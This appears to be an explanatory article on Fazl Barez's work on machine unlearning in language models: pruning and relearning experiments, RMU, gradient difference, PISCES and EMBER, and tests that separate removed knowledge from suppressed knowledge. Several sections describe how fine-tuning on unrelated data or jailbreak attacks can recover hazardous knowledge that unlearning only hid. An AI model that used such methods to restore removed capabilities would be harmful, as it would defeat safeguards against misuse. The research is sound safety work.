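# Fazl Barez's work on concept relearning and the limits of machine unlearning

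## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour, while the rest of its abilities stay intact. Computer scientists first wanted it for privacy, because a model trained on a person's records may still be able to recite them after a company deletes them at her request. AI safety researchers later took it up to see whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from large language models. These models learn from an enormous amount of text, which teaches them some virology and some knowledge of how to break into computer systems, along with grammar and history.

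Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford, has studied this question through both experiment and argument. He leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in Information Engineering, and the university's *Fazl Barez* page lists capability removal among his current projects. In the earlier of his two main papers on the subject, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024) switched off the parts of small language models that responded most strongly to place names, trained the models further, and found that the concept soon came back. The work grew out of a project at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that had run a hackathon on the inner workings of models. It was published in August 2024 in the Findings of ACL 2024, a volume of papers from a large computational linguistics conference in Bangkok.

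*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., January 2025) argues that unlearning is much better suited to removing identifiable data than to controlling what a model can do. The paper has nineteen authors; Barez led the project and wrote most of the text. In the same year, he co-authored PISCES, a method for erasing concepts.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. The activations a layer produces for a token are the model's internal representation of that token at that layer. Training sets the weights, but there is no index of which weights hold which fact. DistilBERT, one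 of the small models in the 2024 experiment, has 66 million weights, and the same weight may help the model process a sentence about anthrax and a sentence about yeast.

### Forget set and retain set

Barez and colleagues require that, after unlearning, a system no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge or behaviour demonstrated by a collection of example texts, called the forget set. Its performance on unrelated tasks must stay the same. A second collection, the retain set, represents everything else. Developers use it to check that other abilities have survived, and many methods also train on it to protect them.

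In a privacy request, the data to forget and the data to keep are clearly defined. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the ideal result exact unlearning. Unlearning is exact if the edited model's weights follow the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch on the training data without the forget set, so matching that model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough.

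Dangerous knowledge rarely comes with such a list of records. A model's knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible may come from thousands of documents that nobody has identified, and a convenient forget set will miss some of them. Filtering the training data and retraining from scratch would avoid this problem, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, considered it impractical at the size of modern training sets. In practice, the forget set is a sample of a few thousand texts about a subject, and the developer trains on it and hopes that the effect spreads to the rest of the subject.

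### Pruning, gradient ascent and RMU

Pruning is the simplest of the methods to picture. Lo and colleagues ran sentences through a model in which every word carried a label, such as "location", and recorded every neuron's activation on each word. They then ranked the neurons by the gap between their average activation on words of one concept and their average on other words. The neurons at the top are the concept neurons, which activate strongly on words belonging to that concept. Finally, they set these neurons' weights to zero. The new weight matrix is $W' = W \odot \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as $W$ and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. A pruned neuron with the weights 0.8, −0.3 and 1.2 ends up with 0, 0 and 0 and no longer responds to any text.

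Pruning leaves every other weight unchanged, but its precision depends entirely on how the neurons are ranked. It removes too much if a neuron that responds to place names also responds to other things, and too little if neurons lower in the ranking also hold some knowledge of places.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. In training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a number called the loss measures how badly it did: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The gradient shows which small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. For unlearning, the developer computes the same loss on the forget set $D_f$,

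$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,\log M(y \mid x),$$

where $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the set. The developer then steps uphill, so that the model becomes steadily worse at predicting these texts.

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Joel Jang and colleagues made models forget chosen strings of text this way, and the larger models lost little or none of their general ability. Forgetting the strings in batches worked better than forgetting them all at once, an early sign that the method works only on small amounts of text at a time. Damage to other knowledge becomes hard to avoid when the target is a broad subject. Some of this damage occurs because different subjects share weights, so a step that makes the model worse at anthrax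 also changes weights it uses for yeast.

The loss formula is also a problem because it has no upper limit. If the model gives the right word a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. At one in a hundred it is 4.6, at one in ten thousand it is 9.2, and it keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes this point about gradient ascent in general: the model can always raise the loss further, if necessary by making other words more likely at the expense of the right one. The corrections do not shrink as forgetting improves, as they do in ordinary training when predictions improve, and *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves for a simplified network that weights and gradients can grow without bound.

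The loss also doesn't distinguish the dangerous words in a text from the harmless ones. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question about when Samuel Paty, a French schoolteacher, was killed. Only the name and the word "killed" relate to the fact, yet the loss also penalises the model on "When", "did" and "get", which it needs for nearly every other question. When a model collapsed completely, it attended to no word of the prompt and produced nonsense. The idea that the penalty on common words causes this collapse is a hypothesis, but it fits how the loss works. The usual remedy adds a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low, with a coefficient to balance the two. Deeb and Roger call this combination gradient difference.

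RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the model's predictions alone and works on its internal representations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The method begins with a frozen copy of the model and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, drawn once and then kept fixed. On each token $t$ of a forget text, training pushes the representation at one chosen layer towards a scaled-up version of that direction:

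$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 .$$

The number $c$ sets how large the random target is. On retain texts, training holds the representation to what the frozen copy produces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2 .$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. When the input is hazardous text, the later layers receive a large, meaningless signal that they cannot process. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower bound, because a squared distance cannot fall below zero.

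Li and colleagues took their forget set from research papers for biosecurity and from passages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for cybersecurity. They found that RMU worked better when the retain set was general Wikipedia text rather than harmless biology and computer science, because training on texts close to the forbidden subject restored some of the forbidden knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a student or a defender would want.

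### Removal and suppression

A score near chance shows that a model no longer gives the right answers, but not why. The web page that accompanied the benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, went further and claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas existing safeguards teach a model to refuse. As evidence it cited resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a safeguard. In the underlying test, an automated attack got the answers out of an ordinary 34-billion-weight model in under 50 steps, but drew only gibberish after 2,500 steps from the model treated with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. The test used one question from each of two fields. Even with thousands of questions, it would have shown only that the attack could not extract the knowledge through prompts, and the weights could still contain it.

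Deeb and Roger's definition distinguishes removing knowledge from suppressing it, which means stopping a model from showing knowledge its weights still contain. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that in a second world it was founded in 1949 and the training texts said so, and that developers in both worlds train a model and then unlearn the date. If the date is gone, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, or $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the true answer. If the weights still differ according to the date, they contain the information, even if the model replies "I don't know" every time. The test applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general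 knowledge, such as whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

Unlearning methods can suppress knowledge unintentionally. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as two components, a backbone that builds the internal representations and a decoder that turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can bring the information in the output close to zero, but it does not change how much the representations encode, which depends only on the backbone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a level between behavioural suppression and removal, at which the representations hold the knowledge in weakened form and an attacker may recover part of it.

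Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether unlearning must remove knowledge or may only suppress it. Their stated goal rules out retaining the knowledge, yet a paragraph later they describe unlearning for safety as "suppression or removal". They are blunter about existing methods, writing that those based on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or simple weight changes typically mask capabilities and leave the underlying patterns largely untouched. They also cite an analysis of RMU by Andy Arditi, who traced much of its effect to noise that the model injects once it detects a hazardous context. On that reading, much of RMU's effect depends on a mechanism that a later user might disable.

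### Teaching a fact again, or uncovering it

The obvious test for hidden knowledge is to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Researchers call any such return relearning, but the term covers two different events.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the founding date of the World Health Organization, and someone then trains the model on a sentence saying the organisation was founded in 1948. The model now answers 1948. This doesn't show whether the date was still in the weights before that training, since a model that had never been trained on the date would have learned it from the same sentence. Suppose instead that the training texts give the dates of other events and never mention the organisation. If the model again answers 1948, it cannot have learned the date from those texts, so the training must have restored access to a date that was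 still stored in the weights.

Deeb and Roger built their test on the second case. They take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, unlearn them, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. An attacker trains the model on $T$ and then measures its accuracy on $V$. They reason that if unlearning merely hid the facts, it probably hid both groups in the same way, so training that undoes the hiding for $T$ will tend to undo it for $V$. The test works only if a model that had never seen either group would gain nothing on $V$ from training on $T$. Older tests counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the removed facts. Those counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how fast a model that truly lacked the facts would have learned them.

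The difference also determines who can exploit a failure. An attacker who wants to teach a model a dangerous procedure again must already have a text that describes it, and so has less need of the model. An attacker needs far less to uncover knowledge the model still holds. Barez and colleagues point to experiments in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated training data was enough to restore hazardous knowledge.

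All this matters less when the developer keeps the weights private and customers can only send prompts. Suppression that withstands prompts may then be enough, and the developer can repair it when someone gets around it. Li and colleagues intended RMU for this setting. They also allowed for customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, because the developer could apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone.

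Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer repeat the unlearning after further training. Anyone can download the weights and train the model on whatever they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so the unlearning has to survive training by strangers. A service has much the same weakness if it lets customers fine-tune a model and does not repeat the unlearning afterwards. Barez and colleagues identify these two kinds of model as the ones at risk from relearning. The problem persists, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists sixteen unsolved technical challenges for models with public weights, including challenges in training methods.

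## How pruned concepts came back in the 2024 experiment

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller, and they have long known that retraining can restore its accuracy. Much of that evidence came from image networks that had lost neurons at random. Lo and colleagues instead pruned neurons associated with one concept, retrained the model, and looked for that concept in the remaining neurons. They used the term "neuroplasticity" to describe a model regaining lost performance and concepts when it is retrained after pruning.

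### Finding the neurons and cutting them

The experiment used three small models. DistilBERT processes a whole sentence at once, while GPT-2 and its smaller relative DistilGPT2 (82 million weights) process text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Lo and colleagues say GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, but that is the size of its largest version, which has 48 layers. Their GPT-2 results cover only 12 layers, so they almost certainly used the smallest version, which has roughly 124 million weights.

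They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to recognise named entities. The model had to decide whether each word in a news sentence belonged to the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or to no name. The data came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection whose English training set has 14,987 sentences and 7,140 labelled locations.

To rank the neurons for "location names", the team used 5,000 lines of labelled text from another dataset. If $q(z)$ is the list of the neurons' average activations on words with the label $z$, their scores are

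$$r(z) = \sum_{z' \neq z} \lvert q(z) - q(z') \rvert .$$

With only two labels, "location" and "not location", the sum has a single term, the gap between the two averages. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, and so does a neuron with those averages reversed, because the formula ignores the sign of the gap. The ranking therefore mixes true concept neurons with neurons that are less active on place names.

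The team then pruned the top half of the ranking, about 2,700 of 5,376 neurons. The ranking covered DistilBERT's six layers and the word representations that feed them, with 768 neurons in each of the seven. They then retrained the pruned model for up to eight epochs on the same task, with the same settings. The fine-tuning, pruning and retraining took about an hour on one graphics processor, and ranking the neurons took another three and a half hours.

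### How quickly the scores recovered

Lo and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of real names that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

After pruning, DistilBERT's precision was 0.019, meaning about 98 of every 100 names it marked were wrong. Its recall was 0.147, which gives an F1 of 0.034. The figures below are averages over three runs and cover all four kinds of name. The last column is the gain after two epochs divided by the loss from pruning.

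| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs | Share of loss regained after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 98% |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 | 141% |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 | 50% |

In a run that scored place names separately, DistilBERT's F1 on them fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and was back at 0.941 after two epochs of retraining. When the team repeated the procedure with person names, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.020 and then recovered to 0.947.

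But the retraining data included labelled examples of the pruned concept. The model saw 7,140 labelled locations in each of two epochs, and it had originally needed only three epochs to learn the whole task, so its recovery can't show whether any knowledge of place names survived pruning. Filtering sentences that contain the target concept out of the retraining text could have avoided this problem. UnitTestStudio's *LLM Unlearning*, a software package for the same prune-and-retrain routine, does this.

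Extra training also makes the DistilGPT2 result hard to interpret. The model finished at 0.507, well above its starting score of 0.434, and Lo and colleagues suggest that neuroplasticity might improve performance. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT2 had not fully learned the task after three epochs and improved with another eight. Training an unpruned copy for the same eight epochs would have shown which explanation is right, but they report no such comparison.

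Pruning location neurons severely damaged DistilBERT's labelling of every kind of name, not just place names. The team describe the drop on place names as "even more pronounced" than the overall drop, but their figures show it was slightly smaller, at 94.9% against 96%. Pruning person-name neurons reduced overall F1 to 0.037, almost the same score as after pruning location neurons. Both prunings probably removed neurons that the model used for the whole task, in which case the later recovery was largely a recovery of its general labelling ability.

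In larger models, too, it is hard to tell lost knowledge from a lost ability to answer. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned a Llama model with eight billion weights and found that the ability to follow instructions collapsed first. With 30% pruned, its score on one instruction-following test had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning scores were still more than half their original level with 50% pruned. They conclude that much of the loss on a task may come from a failure to respond coherently, which makes a collapsed F1 score weak evidence that a concept has gone.

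The most awkward result for the 2024 paper comes from random pruning. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered DistilGPT2's F1 score by 0.224, more than four times the 0.049 drop from removing its location neurons. Lo and colleagues say this fits their expectations, because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts, and they take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons. I would have expected removing the location neurons to do more damage than random pruning if the ranking had found the neurons that the task depends on.

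The randomly pruned model recovered a smaller share of its loss in two epochs, but it regained more in absolute terms (0.111, compared with 0.069 for the other model). The team ran this comparison only on DistilGPT2, so the effect of random pruning on DistilBERT is unknown.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), targeted pruning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing an equal number of random weights of similar size barely changed harmfulness or general ability.

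### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues also asked which neurons held the concept after retraining. They ranked all the neurons again with the same formula, split the ranking into groups of 100 and gave each group a score, called concept saliency, based on its position. The score runs from close to 0 for the bottom group to 1 for the top group. They counted a neuron as salient if it scored above 0.5.

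The paper's main claim is that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, held 22.1% of the salient neurons, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 9.0%, while layer 4's share had risen from 13.5% to 20.1%, the largest of any layer.

Pruning itself could have produced much of this shift. The team removed the salient neurons, so the last layer lost about 590 of its 768 neurons and kept fewer than 180, while layer 4 lost about 360 and kept about 400. If every surviving neuron had the same chance of ranking high after retraining, layer 4 would end up with about 2.3 times as many salient neurons as the last layer, close to the reported ratio of 2.2. Lo and colleagues describe the percentages as normalised by the number of unpruned neurons in each layer, which would correct for this effect, but the percentages add up to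 100 across the layers, as plain shares of a total would.

Average saliency has a similar weakness, because saliency is a rank within one model. If the pruned half of the neurons stays silent, those neurons show no gap in activation and fall to the bottom of the ranking. The surviving neurons then fill the top half, with an average score of about 0.75, even if they have learned nothing new. In the person-name test, layers 3 to 6 averaged between 0.76 and 0.87 after retraining, whereas the two highest layers had averaged 0.56 and 0.61 before. Most of that rise could come from the silent neurons filling the bottom ranks. Pruning can also change the order of the surviving neurons. When Salim and colleagues ranked the parts of a model by importance before and after pruning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% pruned, but only 0.69 to 0.77 with half pruned. They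 used a different measure of importance, so their result is only indirect evidence that pruning reorders neurons by saliency.

It is also unclear whether the pruned neurons stayed inactive. Lo and colleagues never state that they held the pruned weights at zero during retraining. One of their captions describes pruned neurons as inactive afterwards, but according to their abstract and pseudocode, they tracked the concept in the pruned neurons during retraining, which would make little sense if those neurons could not recover. If retraining could update the pruned weights, some of the concept may have returned to the neurons that had lost it.

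The other two models give the claim less support. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly, but the final layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the largest of any layer. The paper's figures for DistilGPT2 before pruning are inconsistent, with the last layer holding 25.8% of the salient neurons in the concept-pruning results but 7.0% in the random-pruning results. The "before" figures in the random-pruning results closely match the "after" figures in the concept-pruning results, layer by layer, so one set may have its columns reversed. If the concept-pruning columns are reversed, the concept moved towards the last layer.

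Even in DistilBERT, the later layers kept the strongest location neurons. Of the five highly ranked neurons the team lists after two epochs, four are in the last layer and one is in the layer before it. The evidence therefore fits the concept spreading towards the middle layers better than it fits the concept moving to earlier ones.

The team also pruned the neurons for three narrower concepts, the United States, Mexico and Canada, and checked whether the broader concept "North America" returned. They report that it did, though not to a significant extent. Most layers ended with a saliency between 0.45 and 0.65, close to the 0.5 that an average neuron in a full ranking has by definition.

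### Old and new meanings in one neuron

Why would some neurons pick up the lost concept and others not? Lo and colleagues suggest that certain neurons were "primed" for it because they had already represented something similar. To test this, they took the five words that activated a neuron most before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. They converted the words into lists of numbers with Word2Vec, an older tool that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. They then averaged each set of five and compared the averages $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{w}'$:

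$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\bar{w} \cdot \bar{w}'}{\lVert \bar{w} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{w}' \rVert}.$$

The result, concept similarity, is 1 if the two averages point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The team treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 whether or not they had come to represent place names, so similarity could not explain which ones did. For person names, the relationship was reversed. Average similarity was 0.925 in the lowest layer but only 0.107 and 0.043 in the last two, where person names came back most strongly.

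Results for individual neurons are just as mixed. One DistilBERT neuron responded to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro" before pruning and to place names such as "Congo" and "Delhi" afterwards, so it still responded to names. Another switched from numbers such as "106", "39" and "57" to "Lumpur" and "Hampshire". Lo and colleagues point to the wide scatter in both measures, claim only a tendency, and warn against "drawing definite links".

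Their remaining claim is that the retrained neurons became polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Their main example is neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT. Its top words before pruning were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs they were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The final list does mix old and new words, but the neuron was already polysemantic before pruning, since it responded to a year, a metal and a breed of horse. Most of its new words are also nationalities rather than places. In the person-name test, a neuron similarly kept "exist" from its original list and added "Hoover" and "Spencer".

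Lo and colleagues softened this claim before publication. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that their findings demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons. In the published abstract, they wrote "suggests" instead and specified that they tracked the concepts during retraining for named entity recognition. They kept a closing sentence saying that the work "strongly demonstrates" the resilience of concepts in language models.

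### Pruning and recovery in larger models

The 2024 experiment is now dated. Its models had about a hundred million weights or fewer, and the concept it pruned was harmless and simple enough to label word by word. A procedure for growing a pathogen is much more complicated to remove, and to relearn, than the habit of labeling "Damascus" as a place.

In later experiments on larger models, surviving neurons could also take over lost work, though less completely. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming, starting with those least specific to each model's speciality. Because the neurons were removed entirely, fine-tuning could not restore them. With 35% of the neurons gone from the main processing blocks, the seven-billion-weight mathematics model's score on school-level problems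 fell from 94.5% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 73.8%, recovering 44% of the loss. The programming model of the same size recovered 59% of its loss.

Siam and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the neurons most specific to the speciality. Cutting about 10% of them destroyed performance on the target task but left question answering and dialogue relatively stable, a far more selective result than in DistilBERT. They don't report retraining the model after that cut, so we don't know whether a precise removal lasts longer than a crude one.

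Some knowledge may be harder to restore than the 2024 result implies. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored a pruned model's general ability to predict words much better than its ability to retrieve specific facts. General text is a weak test of whether knowledge can be recovered, since an attacker would choose data closer to the knowledge they wanted. *PASER* (2025), a study of how to choose recovery data, found that when pruning had effectively removed the pathways for an ability, that ability improved little, whatever the quality or quantity of the data.

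Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) also applied the idea of neuroplasticity beyond pruning. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, they damaged a model by training it on corrupted data and found that retraining it on the original data restored its original mechanisms.

Lo and colleagues concluded from their result that developers may have to keep editing a model throughout any later training and watch for the concept's return, but this advice doesn't help once outsiders have the weights. In a 2024 funding proposal, *Evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*, Lo and Barez planned to extend the finding to gradient ascent and other methods, and to show that unlearning in general "does not work effectively". They acknowledged that they had tested only pruning and that other methods might behave differently. They planned small experiments that would track concepts through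 retraining, as in the first paper. The output Barez later posted for the project was the 2025 position paper, which supports the broader claim mostly with argument and other people's experiments.

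## Whether removed knowledge is gone or only hidden

Barez and colleagues write that an unlearned model can quickly relearn hazardous knowledge, even from fine-tuning on a small amount of "benign, unrelated data". They cite three studies for quick relearning. One of them, the 2024 pruning experiment, is a poor fit because it removed only harmless concepts and then retrained the models on labelled examples of them. Another, by Deeb and Roger, is much better evidence because its test can separate knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that the retraining supplied.

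### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger retrained a model, mainly Llama 3 8B, on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on the others. They used three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects), and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark with overlapping questions removed. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 others for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method had to do more than block one way of phrasing a fact.

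They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the questions left out of the retraining. It was at least 88% for every method.

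The 88% recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy as a share of the original model's, not the share of lost accuracy that came back. Suppose the original model scores 80% on questions with four options. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which gives it a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, which preserves roughly 83% of the original margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge is still there. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates.

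They also checked the test itself. A model that had never seen a set of randomly invented birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining taught it very little about the held-out birthdays. They then built a model in which the facts were certain to be hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

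A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others. How the model learned the facts also matters. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it was high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove. Experiments that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as coding, which can't be split into independent facts.

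### Erasing a concept with PISCES

Gradient difference and RMU both train a model away from a set of texts. With PISCES, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, instead locate a concept in the weights and edit it there. Barez is one of the five authors. They work on the blocks of neurons, called MLPs, that hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of such a block is a sum over its neurons,

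$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed list of weights that the neuron adds to the output when it is active. One such vector often mixes several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many vectors, which is why pruning whole neurons is so imprecise.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent each vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection, and to rebuild the vector from them. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name. The team interpret each feature by computing which words it makes the model more or less likely to produce. They keep a feature if either the words it promotes most or the words it suppresses most mostly belong to the concept, and they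 check the list by hand.

Next they run every vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ through the autoencoder to see how strongly it contains each of these features. They edit only the vectors that contain a feature strongly, because rebuilding each vector introduces small errors that add up. They replace the feature's value there with a negative one, so that the neuron now counteracts the concept. Suppose the highest value of a feature in any vector is 2, the threshold is half of that, and the editing strength is 4. A vector with the value 1.5 gets −8, while a vector with 0.6 stays as it was. They then rebuild the edited vectors and write them back into the model, which needs no further training.

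The team erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, and asked 50 open questions about each. They then removed every passage that contained an answer from a set of texts about the concept, fine-tuned the edited models on the rest, and asked the questions again. This is a less strict version of Deeb and Roger's test, since a model might infer some answers from other text about the same concept. The figures below are percentages of each model's original accuracy, except for the share of lost accuracy regained, which is calculated from the two columns before it. MEMIT is an older method that edits individual facts in the weights.

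| Model and method | After erasure | After relearning | Share of lost accuracy regained | Accuracy on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 63% | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 93% | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 100.8 | 101% | 58.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 43% | 84.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 74% | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 43% | 38.0 |

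PISCES and RMU look almost the same on Llama before retraining, but retraining restores nearly everything RMU suppressed and about 63% of what PISCES suppressed. PISCES is a real improvement, but it has not removed a concept if retraining restores more than half of it.

On Gemma, MEMIT matched PISCES after relearning but did much more damage to the model, which kept only 38% of its accuracy on related subjects, 57% of its MMLU score and about half of its score for coherent writing. A model this damaged may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the concept. On Llama, where MEMIT did less damage, relearning restored all the lost accuracy.

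PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had such features, and worse on uranium, which did not. This is a problem for safety, because the knowledge that developers would want to remove is much closer to uranium than to golf.

### EMBER and the word embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that erased knowledge might survive in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Most erasure methods leave these unchanged. Clara Suslik and Mor Geva had earlier co-written PISCES, but Barez did not take part in this later work.

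Their method, EMBER, writes the embedding of a token $t$ as a sum of directions that it shares with other tokens, plus a remainder:

$$\mathbf{e}_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t .$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a direction and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of it in the token. For example, "Hogwarts" and "wand" should share a direction that "Tuesday" lacks. The team keep a direction if it meets two conditions. It must be, on average, more than twice as strong in tokens found only in texts about the concept as in tokens found only in neutral texts, and another language model must also classify it as representing the concept. They then subtract the direction from the concept's tokens. This changes at most 174 tokens in Llama's vocabulary for any one concept.

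Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts with four-option questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining it with their own edit of the MLP blocks lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 29.1%, and relearning raised it only to 35%. After relearning, accuracy was 70% with RMU and 76% with CRISP, a fine-tuning method that also uses sparse autoencoders. Adding EMBER lowered these figures to 47% and 52%. On Gemma, it reduced accuracy after relearning by less, from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

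EMBER's 35% is not directly comparable with the 65.4% for PISCES. The PISCES figure is a share of the model's original accuracy on open questions, while EMBER's is a raw score on questions where guessing earns 25%. At 35%, Llama has about 17% of its original margin over guessing, compared with about 76% at RMU's 70%.

PISCES is missing from EMBER's main comparison because, according to Suslik and colleagues, it suppresses written answers but does poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model edited with PISCES may therefore still pick correct answers that it can no longer write, which would suggest that the knowledge is hidden rather than removed.

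EMBER also has drawbacks. With the combined method, Llama's accuracy on related subjects fell from 92.4% to 76.4%, about as far as with RMU alone. After the team erased Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The 35% may also slightly understate how much the model relearns. When the team repeated the experiment on five concepts with five random starting points, accuracy after relearning averaged 40.8%.

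### Which texts bring knowledge back

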